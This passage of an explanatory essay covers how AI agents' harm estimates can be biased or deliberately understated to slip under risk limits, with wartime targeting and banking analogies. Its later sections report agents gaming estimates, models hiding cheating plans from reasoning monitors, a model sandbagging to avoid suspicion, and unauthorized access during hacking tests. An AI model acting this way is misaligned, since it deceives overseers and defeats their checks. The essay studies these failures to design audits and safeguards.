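Several of the method's flaws tend to make the estimate too low. When a phone loses power or the network fails, its owner seems to have left. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that Israel had cut all power lines to Gaza and that Gaza's only power station had stopped working. It also found that population figures the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake matched a ten-year-old census, though it couldn't confirm how the military used them. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* adds that young children and some elderly people don't carry phones.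 Because the method compares phone use with prewar levels, this lowers the estimate only if people without phones were less likely to leave.

Other flaws could make the estimate wrong in either direction. Officers said hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. People also crowd together in wartime instead of staying evenly spread. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with 16 prewar residents each, and 20% remain. The method estimates 3.2 people per house, or 320 in total. If those 320 people have gathered in eight houses of 40, the total is right, but the estimate for every house is wrong. With a limit of 20 civilians per strike, all 100 houses pass, including the eight that hold 40 people each.

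Something similar seems to have happened to the Malaka family. Before the war, 16 of them lived in a three-story house on the edge of Gaza City. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were sheltering there when an Israeli strike hit it on November 16, 2023, and that at least 42 died. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Most people had left the neighborhood by then, so the phone method would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians in the house.

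On October 7, hours after the Hamas attack on Israel began, the military's leadership also raised the limit, authorizing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. They could sometimes risk five civilians, and rarely ten or more. A higher limit makes underestimates more dangerous. If the estimates are a third of the true figures, raising the limit from 5 to 20 raises the number of people a strike can endanger from 15 to 60.

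On October 8, a further order capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. The military removed this cap two days later. Such a cap can still work when people crowd together, because the errors for individual buildings cancel out in the total. It would not correct for dead phones, which lower the total as well as the estimates for individual buildings. Caps can also backfire. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have taken the 500 as a quota to reach.

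The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the conflict unprecedented and said that the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected which precautions were feasible. Its statement did not address the Times's questions about the phone method. Just Security expects the military to argue that it couldn't get better information early in the war, and that a statistical estimate was better than none. That argument may hold for some urgent strikes, but it is weaker as a general defense because Israel had dozens of drones and cameras over Gaza and, according to Just Security, could observe any building within minutes. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who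 posed no imminent threat.

### Choosing the lowest of several estimates

Even with good data, choosing between plans can make an estimate too low. Suppose an agent can carry out its task in ten ways, each with a true harm of 10 in some unit, and the limit is 6, so no plan should pass. The estimator is right on average, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of its estimates are within 3 of the truth. A single plan passes if its estimate is at least 4 too low, or 1.33 standard deviations, which happens 9% of the time.

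But if the errors are independent and the agent gets estimates for all ten plans, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.091)^10 ≈ 62%

The lowest of the ten estimates averages 5.4, so if an agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will usually be under the limit even though the plan's true harm is 10. With 50 plans, at least one estimate would be under the limit 99% of the time.

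Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. When people choose the option that looks best, they tend to choose one whose estimate is too favorable, so they are disappointed on average even if the estimates have no overall bias. This can happen without any attempt by the agent to deceive, when it looks for a safer plan because its first proposal is over the limit, as it should. If the plans differ in their true harm, the agent will often find one that is safer, but usually not as safe as estimated.

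The estimator can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar plans. If the true harms of such plans are normally distributed around a mean μ, with standard deviation s, and the estimator's standard error is e, the corrected figure is

corrected estimate = μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (raw estimate − μ)

If μ = 10 and s = e = 3, the fraction is one half. A raw estimate of 5.4 becomes 7.7, so the plan goes to a person. A plan needs a raw estimate of 2 or lower to pass. In the example where all ten plans have the same true harm, s is zero and every corrected estimate is 10.

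The corrected estimates are calibrated, so among plans with a corrected estimate of 6, the true harm averages 6. The raw estimates were only unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of one plan would average out to its true harm. This weaker property doesn't protect against choosing a plan because its estimate happened to be too low. A principal should therefore check whether an estimator is calibrated on the plans agents actually submit, not only whether its errors average zero.

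A second estimate also helps if its errors are independent of the first one's errors. When every plan has to pass twice, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through falls from 62% to about 8%. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so the second estimate should come from a different model, a person or a test on a copy of the data.

### How well language models estimate risk

Agents are often badly calibrated about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for the probability that they would succeed at a task before, during and after the attempt. The agents were overconfident in every version of the test. Some predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. A harm estimate based on their predicted failure rate (23%, compared with an actual 78%) would have been less than a third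 of the right size, although not every failure causes harm and an agent can cause harm while succeeding at its task.

Agents tended to be better at telling likely successes from likely failures before they started than when they reviewed the finished work, even though they had more information at review. The difference wasn't always statistically significant. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. This suggests that the company could improve harm estimates just by changing the question. Instead of asking "Is this deletion safe?", it can ask the estimator to find how the deletion would go wrong.

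On average, agents in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also predicted higher scores than they achieved. Giving them more information about the task, especially about how to carry it out, sharply reduced the error. They also tended to trust tools they hadn't tested. When they could pass astronomy questions to a specialist model that was weaker than the general model they already had, they rarely declined its help.

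An agent may also know that a type of action is dangerous but fail to recognize it in its own work. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether agents knew an action was dangerous in general, whether they could identify the danger in a record of a task, and whether they avoided the action themselves. Models often knew, for example, that a command that deletes everything on a computer is dangerous, but then missed the danger in a record or carried out the action. Adding a separate verifier, along with a component that rewrote the specific situation as an abstract description before the verifier judged it, cut risky actions by 55.3% compared with agents that had only basic instructions.

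Models do much better when they estimate something other than their own work and have relevant data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of five simulated experts, each panel played by one language model, estimated how well an AI agent would do on tests of hacking ability. They saw other agents' results but not that agent's. On three sets of tests, their estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while predicting the average of the other agents would have been off by 12.3 to 20 points. One model without extended reasoning did worse on one test, with an average error of 10.8 points.

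The panels' expected calibration error was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. To compute this common measure, researchers group predictions of similar size and compare each group's average with what happened:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |average prediction − actual rate|

A low calibration error is reassuring for ordinary events but not for rare harms. If an estimator gives every action a 0.01% chance of harm when the true chance is 1%, its calibration error is less than one percentage point, even though its estimates are too low by a factor of 100. For a possible loss of $500,000, it would estimate an expected harm of $50 instead of $5,000.

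*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can be calibrated at each step without being calibrated over a whole task. As with the 1,000 small risks described earlier, the chance of harm over the task depends on whether the steps fail independently or all together, and estimates for single steps don't show which. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore has an agent estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, and checks those estimates against the final outcome. A harm estimator could do the same with the probability of eventual harm.

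Some of the overconfidence may come from how developers train models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that language models are often well calibrated after initial training on text, and that later training to make them useful can make their calibration worse. If so, developers could preserve calibration instead of creating it. Until then, a company has to measure how far off its estimator is.

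### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The obvious way to measure bias is to record each prediction and check what happened. The US military apparently never did this systematically for its collateral damage estimates. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 article that Larry Lewis co-wrote, said that the formal process had "never been calibrated with real world data". It pointed out that if the estimates are too high in some situations, the military is holding back from strikes unnecessarily, and if they are too low, it is killing civilians it didn't expect to kill.

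Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that many factors affect civilian casualties, including what the enemy does, so it is "generally not practical" to produce statistics that isolate how well one estimation tool reduces casualties. Lewis strongly disagreed, saying such statistics were needed because predicted and actual damage differ. Marc Garlasco traced the lack of checks to the end of ground investigations in Afghanistan in 2015. He had investigated airstrikes in dangerous areas for the United Nations, and argued that if the UN could do such investigations, the Pentagon could too.

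Checking the tool's predictions requires only a prediction and a casualty count for each strike. Howard's reply is instead about how many lives the tool saves, and measuring that would require knowing what would have happened without it.

Getting an accurate count is harder. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly when strikes hit buildings. From 2015 to 2017, reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified. The New York Times reviewed Pentagon records and found that the bombs nearly always hit their targets, but predictions of the danger to civilians were often wrong. Its reporters on the ground also found hundreds of deaths that the military hadn't counted. If the counts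 are too low, comparing estimates with them will make bad estimates look accurate.

Kingsley reports that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians killed in Gaza, even when it reviewed a strike, so officers had almost no way to assess the phone method. The lack of checks is a better objection to the method than its use of statistics, which can be accurate. Just Security recounts that Allied statisticians in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 tanks a month, while traditional intelligence suggested 1,400. German records later gave the figure as 245.

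A company can check an AI agent's estimates more easily, because it can log every prediction automatically and often see the result. Suppose the storage agent has deleted 2,000 sets of old backups, each with an estimated 2% chance that somebody would need it. The company should expect that somebody needed 40 of them. If somebody needed 80, the actual rate was 4%, and the expected harm of deleting a set is $800 instead of $400. That is over the $500 limit, so the next deletion goes to the engineer.

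Some harm takes time to appear. A team that uses a database once a year may not miss it for eleven months, so the company shouldn't count a deletion as harmless the next morning. The company also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had allowed the actions it refused, but it could run some of them on a copy of the system to find out.

Statistical software can make the correction for a whole range of scores at once. A common method, Platt scaling, converts an estimator's raw score x into a probability:

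probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Platt scaling chooses its two parameters, a and b, to fit past outcomes. In *NEXUS* (2026), the estimator scored an agent's plan from nine features, such as its length, its cost and whether it included irreversible steps. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error to about a sixth or a seventh of its original size. However, the plans were synthetic, and the test set had only about 60 of them, too few to measure rare harms. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features of an agent's entire run, including how stable it was from step to step, and reports better calibration than other methods on eight benchmarks. Its method predicts whether the agent will succeed, so a company would have to retrain it on records of harm.

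Recalibration can't add information that the estimator lacks. If the estimator gives a crowded house and an empty one the same estimate, raising both estimates will stop more strikes on crowded houses but also more on empty ones, and someone would have to look at the houses to tell which are crowded.

### Safety margins

Instead of correcting an estimate, a principal can add a margin for error, as the military does when it rounds its hazard distances up. Suppose again that the limit is 6 and the standard error is 3. If the principal wants any plan whose true harm is above 6 to have at most a 5% chance of passing, she should require

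estimate + 1.645 × 3 ≤ 6

so only estimates of about 1.1 or lower pass. A plan with a true harm of 10 now passes about 0.1% of the time, and the chance that any of ten such plans passes falls from 62% to about 1.4%. But the margin also stops safe plans. One with a true harm of 3 passed 84% of the time without the margin and passes only 26% of the time with it.

Plans just over the limit are harder to stop if the agent can try several. With ten such plans, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one gets through 40% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the principal would have to lower each plan's chance to about 0.5%. The margin would then be 7.7, which is larger than the limit, so a plan could pass only if its estimated harm was negative. She would need a more precise estimator instead, because widening the margin would send everything to a person.

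Margins also don't correct for a harm that the estimate leaves out entirely. If the planners in Mosul assumed that nobody was in the building, doubling their estimate would still have given zero.

### Conformal risk control

A principal can also let past outcomes determine how low a score has to be before the agent may act alone. A statistical method called conformal risk control does this with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the estimator being any good. The company collects n past proposals with known outcomes. For each possible threshold t, it counts the proposals, k(t), that scored below t and turned out to be harmful. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

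(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest risk that the principal accepts. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next action is a harmful one. With 999 past proposals and an α of 1%, the company can choose the highest threshold that would have let through no more than nine harmful ones. The probability that the agent's next proposal both passes and causes harm is then at most 1%.

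A bad estimator doesn't break this guarantee, but it makes the threshold so low that few actions pass. The same method works for losses in dollars if there is a largest possible loss, M. The condition becomes

(total past losses below the threshold + M) / (n + 1) ≤ κ

where κ is the largest acceptable average loss per proposal. If M is $500,000 and κ is $500, the company needs at least 999 past proposals, even if none of them caused a loss.

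The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the next proposal resembles the past ones as if it had been drawn at random from a shuffled pile of all of them. This assumption fails if the company switches to a new model, gives the agent a different kind of work or comes under attack. It also fails if the company collected ordinary proposals but the agent now submits the best-looking of ten plans. If the past proposals come from the same kind of search, the method accounts for the optimizer's curse automatically.

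The 1% is also an average over all proposals. If only a tenth of them pass, up to 10% of those that pass could be harmful. The agent could also meet the overall target by being very safe with temporary files while being dangerous with databases, so the company should set a separate threshold for each if it has enough data.

### The shortage of evidence about rare harms

For the worst harms, it seldom does. If an action has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

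(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of thumb for raising an agent's limit is based on how many harmless actions it takes to show that harm is rare. After 300 harmless actions, the rate of harm could still be 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 harmless actions. If one action causes harm, it needs about 47,000 actions in total. Conformal risk control needs at least 9,999 harmless proposals for the same rate. It needs fewer because it controls the risk on average and doesn't promise 95% confidence about the true rate.

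An agent that deletes 1,000 temporary files a day could reach 30,000 deletions in a month, while one that deletes a database each week would need more than 570 years. The company could run the trials on copies of its systems instead, but the results would apply to the real systems only if the copies had the same unexpected features. The copies will probably lack any link or dependency that nobody knows about.

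Another option is to break the harm into steps that are each common enough to measure. Suppose a database is lost only if the agent picks the wrong target and the backup fails. If each step is tested about 300 times without a failure, we can be 95% confident for each that its failure rate is below 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is then below 1 in 10,000. This takes about 600 trials, while testing for the combined failure directly would take about 30,000. But the two failures can easily have a common cause. When the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database, the same call deleted the backups.

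## Gamed estimates and how to deter gaming

The errors described so far could happen even if everyone involved wanted an accurate estimate. But a risk limit gives anyone rewarded for finishing a task a reason to game the harm estimate, which means lowering it without lowering the harm. If the estimate falls below the limit, the work goes ahead with no delay and no chance of a refusal.

Suppose deleting a set of old backups has an expected harm of $600 and the agent's limit is $500. The agent can avoid asking the engineer by making its estimate one-sixth too low. For the shared database, which has an expected harm of $150,000, the estimate would have to be 300 times too low. The temptation to underestimate is therefore greatest when the expected harm is just above the limit, because a small understatement is enough and looks like an honest difference of opinion.

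The agent isn't the only party with a motive. The engineer wants her server working again, and the company that sells the agent wants customers to see few interruptions. Any of them could game the estimate in several ways:

- Shading the number: the estimator reports a 2.5% chance of harm when the evidence supports 3%.
- Choosing a kinder model: somebody replaces the estimator with one that gives lower figures for the same actions.
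- Splitting: one action above the limit becomes several actions below it.
- Moving the harm: the damage falls into a category that nobody counts, such as another team's lost working time.
- Persuading the estimator: the agent describes the action in a way that makes it look safer than it is.

Most of these can also happen for innocent reasons. A new model may give lower figures because the old one was too cautious, and deleting files in stages is safer if somebody can stop halfway. The important question is whether the harm fell along with the estimate, which can be hard to tell at the time, as a case in banking shows.

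### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, ran a portfolio of credit derivatives from London. These contracts pay out depending on whether companies default on their debts. The portfolio's positions grew so large that other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case.

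The bank limited the office's value at risk, the loss that its positions should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012 the office went over its limit and pushed the bank over the bankwide limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the bankwide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its measured value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million.

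Under the new model, the same positions counted as $66 million instead of $132 million, so changing the model had the same effect as doubling the limit, without anyone having to ask for a doubled limit. The traders kept buying, and the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

Other measures did raise alarms. The office breached its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of the year, and managers mostly responded by raising the limits or ignoring the breaches. One of the bank's risk measures projected that the portfolio could lose more than $6 billion in a year, but the office's senior risk officer thought the figures looked like "garbage". The traders had also begun valuing their positions at the favorable end of the range of market prices instead of the middle, and JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter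 income by $660 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. Work on the new model had begun months before the January breach, and people in the office believed the old one overstated the risk. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet behind the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. That could have been an honest mistake, but people who want a lower number have little reason to look for errors in a model that produces it. If the mistake had doubled the measured risk instead, they would probably have caught it within a few days.

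A company can bias an agent's estimates in the same way without being dishonest. If its staff recheck only the estimates that stop work, they will correct overestimates but miss underestimates.

### Banks that are short of capital

Several statistical studies suggest that many banks understate their risk when the incentive is strong, which one scandal alone can't show. Regulators let large banks measure risk with their own models, and require banks that report more risk to hold more capital. A bank with little capital to spare therefore gains most from reporting a low figure.

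Value at risk is easy to check in hindsight. If a bank reports a loss that it should exceed on 1% of days, its actual losses should exceed that figure two or three times in 250 trading days. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used this check and found that after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figures substantially more often in the next quarter. The underreporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

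Bad luck could explain part of that pattern, since a bank in trouble may have faced market changes that its model didn't predict. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoided this problem by comparing estimates from banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower. Each bank had estimated the probability that the borrower would default, so differences between borrowers couldn't explain differences between the estimates. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates.

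Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Loans that banks assessed with their own models needed less capital than loans under the older, fixed rules, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests the banks knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated.

These researchers used interest rates and shared loans to get a second opinion from a party with a different stake. A company could do the same by having several estimators assess the risk of the same proposed action, with only one of them standing to gain if the action goes ahead. If that estimator's figures are consistently lower than the others', and the gap widens as the estimates approach the limit, the incentive is probably distorting its estimates.

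### Low estimates without intent

Unlike a bank employee who picks a convenient model, an AI agent can learn to give low estimates without any idea that it is doing so. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training makes whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the agent may proceed only when its own harm estimate is low enough, attempts with low estimates will tend to finish sooner and score higher.

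Suppose that an agent in training is unsure about an action and estimates its expected harm at $400 half the time and $600 the other half. With a limit of $500, the $400 attempts score slightly higher because nobody interrupts them. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the low estimate by

e^(η × Δ)

where Δ is the difference in score and η is the speed of learning. If η × Δ is 0.02, the odds after 200 rounds are e^4, or about 55 to 1, so the agent gives the low estimate 98% of the time. It never had to represent the limit, the engineer or the idea of deception. The training process selected the habit because it paid.

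Which remedies will work depends on whether an agent gives low estimates out of habit or deliberately. An agent that does so out of habit will give the same low estimates whether or not anyone is checking, so an ordinary test will find them, and the company can correct them like any other bias. An agent that does so deliberately may estimate honestly whenever it expects a check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction. A model can cheat on a programming test through a narrow learned trick, such as always skipping the difficult tests, without reasoning about how anyone scores it. The paper calls a model "reward-seeking" if it has some idea of what its grader rewards and adjusts its behavior to that idea. The grader may be the automatic process that scores the model in training, a test, or a monitor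 that watches it in use.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that does what its developer wants and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two agree. Asking directly doesn't help much either, since some models recognize the question as a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed and looked for a change in what it did:

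1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, from which it would learn that the grader prefers one thing and the developer or users prefer the opposite.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what the grader supposedly preferred.

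The comparison needs two conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, a model that learned only what the grader liked might have inferred that users liked it too, and done it to please them. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

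They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The first tests used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later copies tended to side with the grader more, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives the results:

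| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Its behavior changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. So the same model could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it thought would score well.

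These results make gamed harm estimates more plausible, because a system that checks an agent's estimates is a kind of grader. An agent like the late copy might report harm accurately if it believed that accurate estimates scored well, and understate harm if it believed that only finished tasks scored well. But Højmark and colleagues did not ask any model to estimate harm. They limit their claims to the programming settings they tested, and the copies of o3 had not gone through the safety training that a released model gets.

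The closest evidence about harm itself is the investigation of Claude Mythos 5 described earlier, in which every type of invalid argument favored the conclusion that the model's target wasn't a real person. In that study, models were asked to judge the harm of an attack but gained nothing from a lower answer. A more direct test would have an agent estimate the harm of the same action under several limits. The harm of deleting a set of backups doesn't depend on whether the limit is $500 or $5,000, so an honest estimate shouldn't either. An agent that reads the limit in its instructions might suspect a test, in which case the two-copy method would be a better way to teach it the limit.

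A company can also look for gaming in its records. If an agent understates its estimates to get under the limit, many of them will be just below it and few just above. An agent that honestly revises its plans until they pass will produce the same pattern, but comparing the estimates with actual losses helps distinguish the two. A thousand actions with estimates of about $490 each should cost about $490,000 in total. If they cost $700,000, the plans were riskier than the agent reported. The cause could still be the optimizer's curse described earlier rather than gaming, but either one justifies a stricter check on estimates in that range.

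### How many audits, and how large a penalty

An audit deters gaming if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. Let g be the gain from understating the harm, q the chance of being caught, and F the penalty. Honesty pays when

q × F ≥ g

With a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be at least 20 times the gain to deter cheating. If the cheat also has to give back the gain when caught, 19 times the gain is enough, because the condition becomes q × F ≥ (1 − q) × g, where q is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and g is the gain.

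If audits miss some understatements, the chance of being caught is lower than the audit rate. When an audit finds only half of them, a 5% audit rate gives a 2.5% chance of being caught, and the penalty has to be 40 times the gain to deter gaming. Penalties are often limited, since a trader can lose his job and his bonus but can't repay $6 billion. If the largest possible penalty is five times the gain, the chance of being caught has to be at least 20%.

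Random audits cost less than asking about every action. If a careful audit of one estimate costs $50, auditing 5% of actions costs an average of $2.50 per action, half the price of the engineer's five-minute review. The company could audit more of the estimates just below the limit, where an agent has the most reason to understate the risk. It should choose which estimates to audit after they are submitted, because an agent that knows the choice in advance can be honest about those and understate the rest.

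But a deliberately understated probability is difficult to prove. If an agent reports a 2.5% chance of harm when it should have reported 3%, a single outcome can't show the difference. An auditor would need the outcomes of about 6,400 similar actions to detect it four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. A better audit is to have a more careful estimator repeat the work and compare the two figures, though the auditor must still allow for honest disagreement. Most audits will miss small understatements, so the company should set the limit a little lower than it would with an honest estimator.

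Audits can cover far more than 5% of an agent's activity if another model reads the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, just under 2%. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

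The wider search is reassuring about scale, but the first search didn't include the missing transcripts, so no audit rate would have caught them. Anthropic noticed them while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. A model that reviews transcripts from its own model family may also excuse the same things that the agent excused.

### What counts as a penalty for a model

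A penalty deters a trader because he fears losing his bonus, but it affects a model in training by lowering its score, which makes the behavior that led to the penalty less likely. The audit condition therefore applies even if the model has no knowledge of audits. If training audits 5% of attempts and subtracts 20 times the gain whenever it finds an understatement, understating gains nothing on average. If the penalty is 25 times the gain, understating lowers the average score, and training will gradually remove it. This can be slow because most attempts are not penalized, and training methods that rescale or cap extreme scores may shrink the penalty.

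Once training ends, a score has no such effect. The company can lower the agent's limit, retrain the model or stop using it, but these measures deter the model only if it expects them and they affect what it wants. Nobody can be sure what a model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that it may want something similar to reward rather than reward itself, and that such motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward and carry different risks. For example, the prospect of being replaced next month could deter a model that wants to remain in use, but not one that only wants a high score on its current task.

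Another proposal is to give models something to lose. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving a model what it wants if that is easy to provide, and withholding it when developers notice the model acting dangerously. F in the audit condition would then be the value of what the model loses. This might also make models more willing to reveal such wants. But as a deterrent, it depends on what developers notice, like any other penalty.

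Punishing only the gaming that is detected can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent can understate harm either crudely or subtly. The company checks every attempt, and its detector catches 50% of the crude ones and 2% of the subtle ones. The penalty for being caught is five times the gain from understating the harm.

| Behavior | Average result, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| Honest estimate | 0 |
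| Crude understatement | 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 |
| Subtle understatement | 1 − 0.02 × 5 = +0.9 |

Training will remove crude understatement and encourage the subtle kind. For example, an agent might at first understate its estimates crudely in 20% of attempts, and the detector might raise an alarm in 10% of all attempts. By the end of training, the agent might understate subtly in every attempt, and the detector might raise an alarm in 2%. The company would see alarms fall by four-fifths and could easily conclude that the training had worked.

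Something like this has happened in experiments. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A monitor read the model's written reasoning, which often included explicit plans to cheat. When the researchers penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to leave out these plans but kept cheating.

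Models sometimes act on the possibility of being inspected even without that particular training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also warn that training against misbehavior may change only the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards, not its preferences. The model would then behave well where it expected the new rule to apply, but perhaps not elsewhere.

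Training against every detector would therefore be unwise. A company can use one detector to score the agent in training and hold back a different one to measure independently how often the agent still understates harm. When the second detector finds understated harm, it is better to find out which part of the training rewarded it than to train against that detector too. If training rewarded low estimates because they let the agent skip a question, the company can score the estimates for accuracy alone or stop using them.

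### An estimator with nothing to gain

Having a separate model estimate the risk removes the most obvious motive for a low estimate. This also makes the estimator harder for the agent to persuade, especially if the estimator never receives the agent's arguments, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But a separate estimator isn't necessarily neutral. If its developer trains it on user ratings, and users dislike interruptions, it will learn to give low estimates for the same reason the agent did. The developer should train it on outcomes, and people whose work it delays should not choose it.

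JPMorgan formally had some of this separation. An employee of the Chief Investment Office built the new value-at-risk model, but a separate group at the bank had to review it. The reviewers approved it quickly, while the office was over its limit, and left known problems for later.

A more mechanical rule would have helped. Before replacing an estimator, the company should run the old and new ones on the same set of past actions. If the new one gives figures half as large, the company should cut the limit from $500 to $250 until someone shows that the lower figures are more accurate. On average, about the same actions would then go to a person as before. If the company wants to send fewer actions to a person, whoever has authority over the limit can openly raise it.

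A company that still needs the agent's own estimate, perhaps because only the agent has read the files, can pay it to be accurate. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it really believes. The best-known one, the Brier score, charges

(r − outcome)²

where r is the reported probability, and the outcome is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average charge is

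p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r = p. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by reporting honestly.

An agent that also gains from staying within the limit has a reason to understate the risk, and near the limit the scoring penalty is too small to deter this. Suppose the true chance of harm is 3% and the possible loss is $20,000. The expected harm is $600, but reporting a 2.5% chance would lower the estimate to the $500 limit. The average penalty for this lie is (0.005)², or 0.000025 points. If avoiding the engineer's question is worth $5 to the agent, a point would have to be worth $200,000 to cancel that gain.

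Logarithmic scoring deters understatement of small probabilities better than the Brier score does. The penalty is −ln r if harm occurs and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability of harm. The same understatement raises the average penalty by about 0.00048 points, so a point has to be worth only about $10,400 to deter it. The difference is greater for larger understatements. Reporting 0.01% instead of 1% raises the average penalty by about 0.0001 points under the Brier score and 0.036 under the logarithmic score.

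An estimate also can't be scored if the action is refused, so an agent could avoid a bad score by overstating the risk of any action it was unsure about. Scoring rules therefore suit a separate estimator better than an agent with a task to finish. An estimator that gains nothing from low risk estimates needs only a small reward for accuracy.

### Adding up what belongs together

Accurate scoring doesn't prevent splitting, because every piece can have an honest estimate. The plan to archive the shared database had an expected harm of $2,000. If an agent could divide it into five parts of $400 each, all five would pass a $500 limit. A cumulative monthly budget would eventually stop the agent, but it would also count unrelated work.

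A total for each purpose is more precise. The system adds up the estimated harm of all actions that serve the same request, whichever agents carry them out, and compares the sum with the limit. The five parts then come to $2,000 and go to the engineer together, so she can also see their combined effect.

The agent shouldn't decide which actions belong together, because it could claim a separate purpose for each one. The system can instead group actions by the human request that started the work. This works for "free up space on the server" but not for a standing instruction such as "keep the servers healthy", under which the total harm would grow forever. For long-running work, the company could add up the harm to each thing affected, for example by counting together all the actions that touch one database in a month.

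Harm is hardest to catch when it falls in a category that nobody counts, because neither the estimate nor the total includes it. The company could add a cautious default amount to the total for any effect that doesn't fit its categories, and compare complaints and incident reports with the estimates every few months. If another team keeps losing working hours to the storage agent's cleanups and no estimate has ever included them, lost working hours need their own category. A hard limit is less vulnerable to most of these tactics because it doesn't depend on the size of the estimate, though an agent could still misdescribe the kind of action it is proposing.

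### Outside review

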